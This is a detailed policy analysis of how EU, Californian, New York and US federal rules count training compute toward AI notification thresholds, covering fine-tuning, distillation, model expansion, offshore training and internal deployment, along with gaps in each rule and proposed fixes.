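Developers also divide their work for ordinary reasons, and a rule that adds up all their training compute can treat unrelated projects as one. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses another 10^25 on each of five versions for programming, medicine and other uses. Each version took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, including the base model's training, but the whole family took 1.3 × 10^26. A rule that counted the family's total compute would require notice under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although no single model had reached it.

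The European guidelines leave some doubt about how to count compute for such families. They treat all later development by the provider as part of one model, which suggests a single total. But they also tell providers to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and training the medical version does nothing for the programming version, which suggests separate totals. Separate totals make more sense. A rule could require developers to add up all the compute used to produce each finished version, starting from the first weights, but not to add compute across versions. If the developer later merged two versions, it would add the compute behind both and count their shared base once.

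Restarts cause a smaller problem. When training becomes unstable, a developer may return to a checkpoint from several days earlier and discard the work done since. An estimate based on chip time includes the discarded operations, even though they did not shape the final weights. Experiments raise a similar problem. The Commission does not count compute used for research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, or for tests that only measure the model.

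Seferis and Fist count much more broadly because they want to detect hidden training. Their method adds up all of a customer's jobs that could be training and flags the customer for inspection if the total is too high. They consider false alarms tolerable because only a few companies can pay for frontier training. Heim and colleagues are more cautious about classifying computing jobs automatically, and warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to reports to a regulator. A broad total is easier to defend as a reason to ask a developer what it is doing than as proof that it owed notice.

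### Has a developer done this?

There is no publicly documented case of a developer splitting a training effort to avoid a notification duty. Seferis and Fist analyse hypothetical cases. Kryś and colleagues think newer methods make parallel splitting much more feasible, but they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. Hyperdimensional's commentary expressed little concern about OpenAI and the other leading companies, and more about less familiar actors.

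Developers have had few occasions to split training to avoid notification. When Pistillo and Villalobos checked at the end of 2024, no known model had crossed the executive order's threshold, and the order ended a few weeks later. The European duty, enforceable only since August, counts compute per model, so a single company would gain little by splitting a model's training into successive runs. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of how developers would behave under a rule that counted each run separately and imposed expensive obligations on those above the threshold. Such cases would also be hard to recognise, because a developer that trains in stages to avoid notification may leave the same computing records as one that is waiting for new chips. An investigator would probably need the company's internal plans to tell them apart.

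## Does training that builds on an existing model count?

Further training usually counts if a developer is building on its own model. The EU's guidelines and California's SB 53 both add the computation used in later training to the original total. The rules are weaker when a different company does the extra training. They also leave out some computation that improves a model without adjusting its weights, such as the computation used to train a larger model whose answers the smaller model learns from.

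### From fine-tuning to continued pretraining

Fine-tuning and pre-training use the same basic operations, but Pistillo and Villalobos distinguish them by the amount of training, the type of data and the effect on the model. A company that wants a chatbot to answer in its house style fine-tunes it on a small set of examples, typically with less than 1% of the original training compute. In continued pre-training, a developer resumes training from a checkpoint on a large amount of broad data to add to the model's general knowledge and abilities. A law that exempted "fine-tuning" without defining it would let developers call both fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a developer could then retrain an old model extensively instead of building a new one that would require a notice.

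Building on an existing model can be cheap. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5-397B, a downloadable model from China's Alibaba, for legal, tax and news work. The final training run adjusted all the model's weights, took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, although the whole project cost about $40 million. The average score across the company's benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, while the programming score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The team had at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips, which at 40% utilisation would perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in three weeks, or 6% of the European threshold.

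### How much compute the later stages take

Reinforcement learning has made the later stages of training much larger, and their share of compute may grow further as budgets rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% in models with 50 million parameters to about 28% in models with 680 million. Frontier models are at least hundreds of times larger, so the result suggests that the best share rises with model size but does not show what share leading developers now use.

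*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this training.

Xiaomi reports that 43.8% of the larger sum went to having the model attempt tasks, 12.7% to grading the attempts and 43.5% to adjusting the weights. A law that counted only the computation that adjusts weights would miss more than half of what Xiaomi paid for.

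It would miss a smaller share of the FLOP. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts two operations per parameter to generate each token and six more to train on it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total, excluding grading. Generation probably takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because chips run at a lower fraction of their peak speed when they generate text. A developer that uses the hardware formula for reinforcement learning should therefore estimate utilisation separately for generation and training.

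The developer may not know in advance how long these stages will last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A model that falls short may need another round, which can take the total over the threshold.

### The American rules

President Biden's executive order did not specify whether the compute used for fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. The Commerce Department could have settled the question when it defined the technical conditions for reporting, but it never issued a final rule.

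The State of California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) had a separate test for fine-tuning. A model was "covered" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. If it used less compute but still spent more than $10 million, it created a "covered model derivative". The original developer had to consider the risks of derivatives in its safety protocol and be able to shut down those it controlled.

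If a company had added 4 × 10^25 operations to a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 to train, the result would have been a new covered model. If the original model had taken only 9 × 10^25, the fine-tuning test would not have applied. Coverage would then have depended on whether the two amounts were counted together under the main category, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26.

The $10 million minimum for derivatives left another gap. Under a literal reading, a copy of a covered model that someone had fine-tuned for $2 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, even if the fine-tuning had removed its safeguards. This may have been a drafting error. A legislature that revives the derivative rule could drop the minimum.

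*California SB 53* (2025) has no separate test for training that builds on an existing model. A developer adds the compute for its later changes to that of the "preceding foundation model", even if the earlier model was below the threshold. For example, a developer that adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations to its own model of 9.0 × 10^25 reaches 1.02 × 10^26 and crosses the threshold. Cooley reads New York's nearly identical wording the same way, concluding that post-training can take a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not.

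California's law is less clear if a second company downloads the model and does the extra training. The finished model still appears to be a "frontier model", because the total includes the original run. But read literally, the compute test for developers applies to each company separately, and neither has used more than 10^26 operations, so neither would be a frontier developer. A regulator could reply that the definition of a developer refers back to the rule for adding up stages, so the first company's compute counts toward the second's total. The legislature could settle this by stating that a person's total includes any compute others used to train the model that person starts from.

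### The European one-third test

In the EU, too, the result can depend on who does the training. A provider's later work on its own model belongs to the same lifecycle, so all of it counts. When a downstream company further trains another company's model, the European Commission first asks whether the change is large enough to make the downstream company a provider. Its indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), stresses that this test applies only to downstream companies, so the original developer cannot use it to exclude a small addition.

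Suppose the first company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold, and the second company adds 30%, or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold, but the second company does not become a provider because it added slightly less than one third of the original compute, which is 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Section 3.2.2 of the guidelines requires notice from a modifier that becomes the provider of the changed model, but only if the original was already a model with systemic risk. The original in this example was not, so the section does not apply. The first company has no obvious duty either, because it did not do or commission the extra work. The Commission may therefore never receive notice of a model that is 17% over the threshold.

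| Who adds the compute | Addition | Share of the original | Total | Who must notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first company | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% | 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP | The first company |
| A second company | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% | 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP | Apparently nobody |
| A second company | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 34% | 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP | The second company |

The second company could not be certain of this result. The one-third threshold is only an indicator of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Officials could argue that a change that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP is significant for that reason alone. They could also designate the model as having systemic risk, but they would first have to find out about it.

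The Commission could close the gap by treating a modifier as a provider whenever its work takes the model's cumulative training compute past 10^25 FLOP, however little compute the modifier adds. The one-third test would still protect companies that lightly fine-tune a model already above the threshold.

A relative test makes sense for these companies because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. If the original model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that adds 5 × 10^24 stays below one third of that and does not have to notify. A company that adds 7 × 10^24 becomes a provider and must notify under Section 3.2.2, even though its own training used less compute than the threshold.

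The one-third threshold is also ambiguous when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose a third company takes the model of 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP and adds another 30%, or 3.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.52 × 10^25. If "the original model" means the model the third company started from, the addition is still below one third. If it means the first company's model, the addition is 39% and the third company is a provider. The guidelines could specify that a modifier must count all changes since the last model for which a company accepted a provider's duties.

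The one-third test also appears to use a narrower definition of training compute than the 10^25 threshold does. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to adjusting the weights. Suppose the second company uses 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, a quarter of it to generate attempts. The total equals 40% of the original compute, but the part that adjusts the weights equals only 30%, which is below one third. Officials could object that the broader definition applies when deciding whether a model has systemic risk. The guidelines should state which definition applies to the one-third test.

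If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission replaces the relative test with a fixed one. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model.

This can change the answer for a project like Thomson Reuters'. The Qwen model uses 17 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the original compute was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and an addition of 6 × 10^23 FLOP is 20% of that. But if Thomson Reuters could not estimate the number of tokens, the limit would be only 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the company would be a provider with documentation and copyright duties. It would not have to notify, because even the combined total would be well below 10^25 FLOP.

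### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos recommended in 2025 that the United States count later training towards the 10^26 threshold only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or several. Their test determines whether the extra compute counts at all, whereas the European test determines who is responsible for a modified model. They wanted to exempt light fine-tuning because it is so common. At the end of 2024, the online library Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

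They derived the percentage from the scaling law in the "Chinchilla" paper, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2022. Pistillo and Villalobos use it in this form:

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, and C is the compute. They estimate that the loss varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to the amount of training, so an observer needs a fall of about 2% to be 95% confident of a real improvement. The required increase in compute follows from setting the new loss at 98% of the old:

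(C_new / C_old)^(−0.15) = 0.98

C_new / C_old = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

The calculation is correct, but the exponent does not describe the whole loss. In the Chinchilla paper's formula, part of the loss is fixed, because no amount of training makes text perfectly predictable. An exponent of about 0.15 applies to the part that training can reduce, which is the smaller part in a large model. If that part is one eighth of the total, a 2% fall in the total requires a 16% fall in that part, which takes about 3.2 times the original compute. By this measure, a developer could double a model's compute without a detectable improvement.

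Other evidence suggests that much less than 15% can matter. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to complete long programming tasks, and prediction error on ordinary text is a poor measure of that ability. Because 15% is not a natural boundary, a legislature that chose it would be making a policy choice about how many companies to burden.

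As a counting rule, it also creates a new gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 1.2 × 10^25. The actual total is 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the addition is only 13.3% of the original, so it doesn't count, and the official total stays at 9.0 × 10^25. A model that starts just below the threshold could reach almost 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP this way. SB 53 would count the same addition in full.

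Pistillo and Villalobos also state that, with a 15% test, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This does not follow, because adding 15% to such a model gives 1.725 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold. For a 15% addition to reach the threshold, the original model must have taken about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos may have used 15% of the threshold instead of 15% of the model's own compute.

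Correcting the mistake strengthens their argument that the rule would be easy to enforce. That argument rests partly on a count of fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and with the correct figure, even fewer would have been close enough to the threshold for a 15% addition to matter.

The worry about light fine-tuning is reasonable for models that have already crossed the threshold. Without a minimum amount of added training, every small change to one of these models would produce another model over 10^26 FLOP. Models below the threshold have little need for an exemption, because nearly all of the 80,000 Llama versions would remain far below 10^26 FLOP even if the law counted every operation. A rule could therefore count all later training towards the threshold and use a percentage only to decide when a model that has already crossed it needs a new notice.

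### What the EU counts

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples of compute to include and exclude, and the Commission may change the list of exclusions as technology develops.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the weights | Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates | Repeating calculations to save memory |
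| Making artificial training data | Generating data that is not public, including samples that the provider discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Using other models | Training behind any weights that the provider merges, averages or starts from | Training a teacher model for distillation, or auxiliary models such as reward models |
| Research and testing | Any run whose weights go into the model | Experiments that only teach the researchers something; evaluations and safety tests |

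The rule on discarded data can greatly change how much compute a developer must count. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains on the best tenth. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer must count all of this, which is a fifth of the threshold. If it counted only the compute for the tokens it kept, it would count 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

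Developers can exclude publicly accessible data because they often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a page on the internet. But a developer knows where a dataset came from if it generated the data itself. Under the current wording, it could publish the dataset and argue that the compute used to generate it no longer counts. Developers would be less likely to do this with a valuable dataset, since rivals could use it too. The Commission could prevent this by limiting the exclusion to data that the provider and its affiliates did not generate.

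The guidelines need to be clearer about reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A provider can leave out the compute used to train a reward model, but the guidelines don't mention the compute used to run it. That compute seems to count under the general rule, since the scores steer the training. Saying so in the guidelines would help, because grading took an eighth of Xiaomi's budget for reinforcement learning.

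The AI Act and the Commission's guidelines seem to differ on whether training after release counts. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve the model "prior to deployment". Under the guidelines, providers should keep tracking compute throughout the model's life. A developer that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it further could cite the recital to argue that the later training does not count. The Commission's view fits the purpose of the threshold better, because later training makes the model more capable whether or not customers already use it.

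The American definitions are shorter. California's list includes reinforcement learning, which should cover the attempts a model generates during that stage, but it omits synthetic data for pre-training. Legislators could add "generating training data that is not public" to the list.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The student can learn more from each example than it would from ordinary text, so the developer needs less compute to reach the same performance.

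The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never releases it. The teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token and generates 2 trillion tokens of training data, which takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total under the guidelines is 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although the developer used more than eight times that much compute on the two models combined. Whether the developer had to give notice for the teacher depends on the separate rule about models that never reach the market.

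The result changes if the developer makes the student by cutting down the teacher's own network. The student then starts from existing weights, and the provider must count the compute used to train them. The total would be at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines are not quite consistent about a provider that distils its own model. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another, and they treat a provider's later development as part of the same model. On that view, all of the teacher's compute might count towards the student's total. But the list excludes a teacher's compute even if the teacher "coincides with the concerned model". A provider would probably rely on that specific exclusion.

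There are good reasons not to always count the teacher's training compute toward the new model's total. A company that uses another company's chatbot to write training examples cannot know how much compute was used to train the chatbot. And if a small model for mobile phones had to count all of a frontier teacher's compute, its developer would have to notify the Commission about a model with modest abilities. Chen and colleagues note that distillation requires a stronger teacher, which the distilled model typically cannot surpass. If so, the teacher is usually the model officials most need to know about, and the best remedy is a duty to notify before training it, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

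Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to about ten times, but their examples measure different things. In one comparison, distilled models matched others with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They also cite MiniMA, which took 50 times less compute than its teacher, and TinyBERT, which was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. A smaller student does not necessarily match its teacher's performance, and its size alone does not show how much compute its training took. They add two related methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a trained teacher guides a student that may overtake it, and this reached the same performance in about a tenth of the steps. "Reincarnation" reuses earlier agents to train new ones. It reduced the compute needed to match an earlier agent by 10 to 15 times, but the compute needed to surpass one by only 2 to 5 times.

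These are 2025 estimates based on older and mostly small models, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers did not design the experiments to measure such savings. The estimates are too uncertain to use as a multiplier in a law. Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for models that reuse others, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. As more developers train on text that other models wrote, the lower threshold could become the usual one.

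Their other suggestion is to cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold. New York's legislature first adopted a version of this with a minimum size. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's final training run cost more than $5 million. That was enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the time, when 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million. The minimum exempted small students, but the definition of distillation covered only supervised learning from a larger model by a student with similar capabilities. A student trained by reinforcement learning on a teacher's grades would have fallen outside it.

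Cooley reports that New York removed the distillation clause in March 2026, when it adopted California's definition of a frontier model. A student model now counts only if its own total compute exceeds 10^26 operations. To restore the clause, a legislature could cover any model trained substantially on the outputs or grades of a model above the threshold, while keeping a minimum for the student's own compute.

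### Enlarging a model

Developers can also use model expansion, which means adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing to train the larger model. It learns faster than a model that starts from random weights, because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76% of training compute. The 76% comes from an image model. In the same experiment, the savings for two small language models were 60% for a GPT-style model and 39% for BERT. Another expansion method saved 45% on BERT and 22% on a version of GPT-2. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

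Enlarging an existing model creates little difficulty for a rule that counts the compute used to train the inherited weights. If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model and another 6 × 10^24 to train the enlarged one, the total under the European rules is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total under SB 53 should be the same, since enlarging a model and training it further is a material modification.

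The compute that the developer saved is still not counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would compensate by lowering the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States, or even 2 × 10^25. But better data and better algorithms also save compute, and a legislature that adjusted the threshold for one technique would have trouble explaining why it ignored the others. It would be simpler to review the general threshold regularly and let officials designate unusually capable models below it.

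### Spending compute when the model is used

Finally, a developer can give a finished model more computation for each request. The model can reason for longer, or write many answers so that a program can pick the best one. This improves the results but leaves the weights unchanged, so neither the European nor the American definitions count it as training.

Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and programming, the tradeoff extends to 100,000 to a million times more compute per request, which replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. By these estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP if its developer used a thousand times the usual compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat such a model as having crossed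 the threshold.

This would be hard to apply before training. The developer does not yet know how customers will use the model, and the same weights would be above the threshold at one setting and below it at another. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that the higher cost of each request makes the approach unattractive for a service with many users. Cost is a weaker obstacle for someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example to find a serious flaw in widely used software. Developers could state on the notification form how much computation per task they plan to allow in their own tests and in the finished product, without that amount counting toward the training total.

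Some of this computation does count toward the total later. If the developer saves the model's best answers and trains the next version on them, the European guidelines treat those answers as synthetic training data. Unless the data is public, the developer must count the compute used to generate every answer for that purpose, including those it discarded.

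## Does training abroad or on rented foreign compute escape the duty?

Training abroad or on rented foreign compute does not escape the duty under the EU's AI Act, which applies to any developer that supplies its model in Europe, wherever the chips are. Training abroad would escape a rule that covered only domestic data centres, and training through a foreign subsidiary might have escaped the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The main uncertainty in Europe is how the Act treats models that a company keeps for itself or has not yet decided to sell.

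### Four links between a training run and a country

A legislature can tie the duty to where the chips are located, where the developer is based, where the developer sells the model, or where the compute provider is based.

If a notification duty depends on where the chips are, officials have data centres to inspect, and few would dispute that a country may regulate those on its own soil. But this kind of duty is also the easiest to avoid. A developer can rent chips in another country, send its data there and bring back the weights, which fit on one hard drive even for a model with 405 billion parameters.

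The developer's home can mean the country where it is incorporated or the country from which its owners control it. A test based on incorporation is weak because a company can set up a foreign subsidiary cheaply. A test based on control is stronger because the parent could escape the duty only by giving up its power to direct the subsidiary.

A developer that avoids the duty by staying out of the market loses its customers there. But sales begin after training, sometimes many months later, and some models never go on sale. A duty meant to give early warning would then depend on a decision to sell that the developer may not have made when training starts.

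A country can also require its own cloud companies to report on foreign customers, including those that use chips abroad. This requirement does not cover developers that own their chips or rent them from a provider based in another country.

The table applies the four links to four cases. "Home" is the country that makes the rule.

| Case | Chips at home | Developer based or controlled at home | Model supplied at home | Compute provider based at home |
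|---|---|---|---|---|
| A home company trains at its own site abroad | No | Yes | If it sells the model at home | No outside provider |
| A home company's foreign subsidiary trains on chips abroad | No | Only if the test includes control | If the group sells the model at home | Only if it rents from a home cloud company |
| A foreign developer rents chips at home | Yes | No | If it sells the model at home | Usually |
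| A home company trains at home and never releases the model | Yes | Yes | Only if internal use counts | Only if it rents the chips from a home company |

No single link covers every case. A rule that required notice if either the chips or the controlling company were in the country would cover all four, but it would miss a foreign developer that trains abroad and sells to domestic customers. Legislators need the market link to cover that developer.

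### Models trained abroad for the European market

Under the AI Act, the duty to notify depends on whether the model is meant for the European market. A Californian company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in Texas and intends to sell it in Europe has the same duty as a company that trains in Paris. If a company trains a model in France only for customers in Asia, the location of the chips does not create a duty, so Europe could host a very large training run without the European Commission being notified.

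Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they place a model on the market. The notice may be due much earlier, before training starts. A developer entering the European market for the first time can therefore owe notice before it has anyone in Europe for officials to contact. The Act could require developers to appoint the representative by the time notice is due.

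A model can also reach Europe through another company. Suppose an American developer licenses its model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. The European Commission then considers the model to be on the European market and the original developer to be its provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the software company becomes the provider.

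This shifts the duty to a company that cannot give early notice. When that company adds the model to its product, training may have ended months earlier, and the company may not know how much compute the developer used. The exclusion also has to be complete. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models withheld rights from companies based in the EU but allowed Europeans to use products containing the models, so it did not clearly exclude all use. The Commission could improve its guidelines by accepting an exclusion only from developers that take reasonable steps to enforce it.

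### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use their best models internally before anyone else can. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release and cites a 2026 estimate that the most capable internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Developers can use such models to help build the next generation.

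The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but says the relevant obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore limited the exemption to models without systemic risk. On that reading, a developer cannot rely on the exemption for a model above 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission is less explicit in its later answers to common questions. It says internal use counts as placing on the market "at least if" it is essential to a service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there. Other kinds of internal use may also count, but the Commission doesn't say which. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act.

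Pistillo calls this an open question and considers two routes by which the Act could apply. The first is a broad reading of "placing on the market", which the Act defines as the first supply of a model for use on the European market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company arguably does this when it gives its European staff a model to use at work. But the Act has a separate term, "putting into service", for a company's own use of an AI system, and this reading would erase most of the difference between the two.

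Pistillo finds the second route more persuasive. A bare model can do little until a developer connects it to software that lets it run code, search files or use other tools. The model and that software together form an AI system. According to the preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Most serious internal use would therefore bring the model under the Act. He adds that it would be odd for the Act to cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

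Both routes still require a connection to Europe. The connection is fairly clear if a developer's engineers in Paris use the internal system, but if only staff in San Francisco use it, the developer can argue that it has supplied nothing and put nothing into service in the EU. Pistillo describes another case, in which a company runs the system abroad and sends its research results to European staff. The Act covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but the duty to notify concerns models, not systems.

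### The exception for scientific research

A developer might instead claim that its model is for research. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. It is unclear whether training a model to improve the company's future products counts as scientific research.

Pistillo thinks it generally does not, because the preamble treats product-oriented research separately. To find the boundary, he borrows from EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exception could cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception. It would not cover work on making better use of a company's chips, or a reinforcement learning process meant to improve its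 next product.

The analogy has limits. Some pure science is enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, so a large training run is not necessarily commercial. Purpose is also hard to judge when a discovery from basic research later goes into a product. But a developer that uses 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model would have trouble showing that science was its only purpose, especially if it sells similar models.

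### When the developer has not decided on release

Most developers start training before they make a final decision about release. The guidelines ask them to forecast a model's compute but do not specify how likely a European release must be before the duty applies. Suppose a developer starts a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in January, finishes in April and decides in July to sell the model in Europe. If the duty begins only with that decision, the notice comes about three months after training ended.

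The developer could also cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Pistillo finds it unclear whether this covers all of a model's development, including pre-training, or only some of it. On the widest reading, a developer would have no duties until it supplied or used the model, and Article 52's reference to a condition that "will be met" would have almost no effect. The preamble supports early notice because it states that developers can know before training is complete whether they will cross the threshold. A court could reconcile the two provisions by treating Article 52 as a specific exception to Article 2(8), but none has yet done so.

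Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows that a company may withhold a powerful model from Europe for a long time. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that in April 2026 the company limited a preview to a small group of mainly American companies because of the model's hacking abilities, and that the Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed. If any of those companies used the preview in Europe, officials could argue that Anthropic had supplied it there. The reporting covers access to the finished model, not whether Anthropic notified the Commission. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on these models until August.

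The EU could avoid these disputes by requiring any developer with a general-purpose model on the European market to give notice of every new model above the threshold, whatever its plans for that model. Most leading American developers already sell in Europe, so this would cover their unreleased models too. It would not cover a company that has never entered the European market.

### Whom the American proposals would have covered

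Under the Commerce Department's reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), the duty to report depended on who conducted the training. "Covered U.S. persons" included American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, "including foreign branches". The rule did not mention where the chips were located. An American company that trained a model at its own site in Norway would have had to report it.

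A subsidiary, unlike a branch, is legally a separate company. The definition did not mention subsidiaries formed under foreign law, so a Norwegian subsidiary that trained a model by itself was apparently not covered. If engineers at the parent's office in California ran the training remotely, the department could have argued that the parent was conducting it. Read literally, the rule would even have applied individually to an American citizen employed by the subsidiary, though that would be a strange way to reach a corporate project. The department could instead have added "and any entity that a U.S. person controls" to the definition.

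A foreign company that rented chips in Texas did not fit the definition either. The owner of the chips separately had to report a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. But that report would have covered the machines, not the customer's training run.

Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers that used their services to train large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order covered training that took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second.

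These conditions left out slower training. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100 chips would take about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations. Their combined peak speed is only 2 × 10^19 operations per second, so neither the report on large clusters nor the interim test for foreign customers would have applied. Requiring a single data centre also left out training spread over several sites. Since the compute threshold already excludes small projects, a future rule could drop the cluster conditions.

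The department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, and to report within 15 days of learning that one of them was training such a model. How much a cloud company can learn about its customers' work is a separate problem.

The department had not adopted a final version when President Trump revoked the executive order a year later. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on AI training, but it did not affect an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which gave the identity checks another basis. The department did collect some information from American developers through a mandatory survey, which it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models.

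### Developers outside California and New York

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it uses, without requiring an office or chips in California, so a developer in Texas or London can fit the definition. Whether California can enforce the law against that developer depends on its links to the state, such as customers or staff there. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one California still has to make. The most prominent American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in the state, so the question matters mainly for developers based elsewhere.

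The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A chatbot that New Yorkers use probably meets that test even if the developer trained it in another country, but a model that a Californian company trains and uses only in California does not. Neither New York nor California requires advance notice of training, so for now a developer's location affects its duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

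### Where developers train, and why

American companies are building very large data centres abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The first 200 megawatts, planned for 2026, could power more than 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month. But OpenAI could also use the chips to answer users' questions, so the announcement does not establish that it will train frontier models there.

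The evidence of offshore training by Chinese developers is clearer. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that companies including Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. Earlier that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data for use on about 300 rented servers. If each server had eight chips comparable to the H100, the company would have needed about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

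These companies had ordinary commercial reasons to go abroad. American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but in 2025 they generally did not prevent a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a third country. American developers want electricity and investment, and host governments may offer both. The companies also had no domestic notification duty to escape. The American duty ended in January 2025, and China requires companies to register public chatbots before launch but does not require notice before training. Training in Malaysia does not change a developer's position under the European rule.

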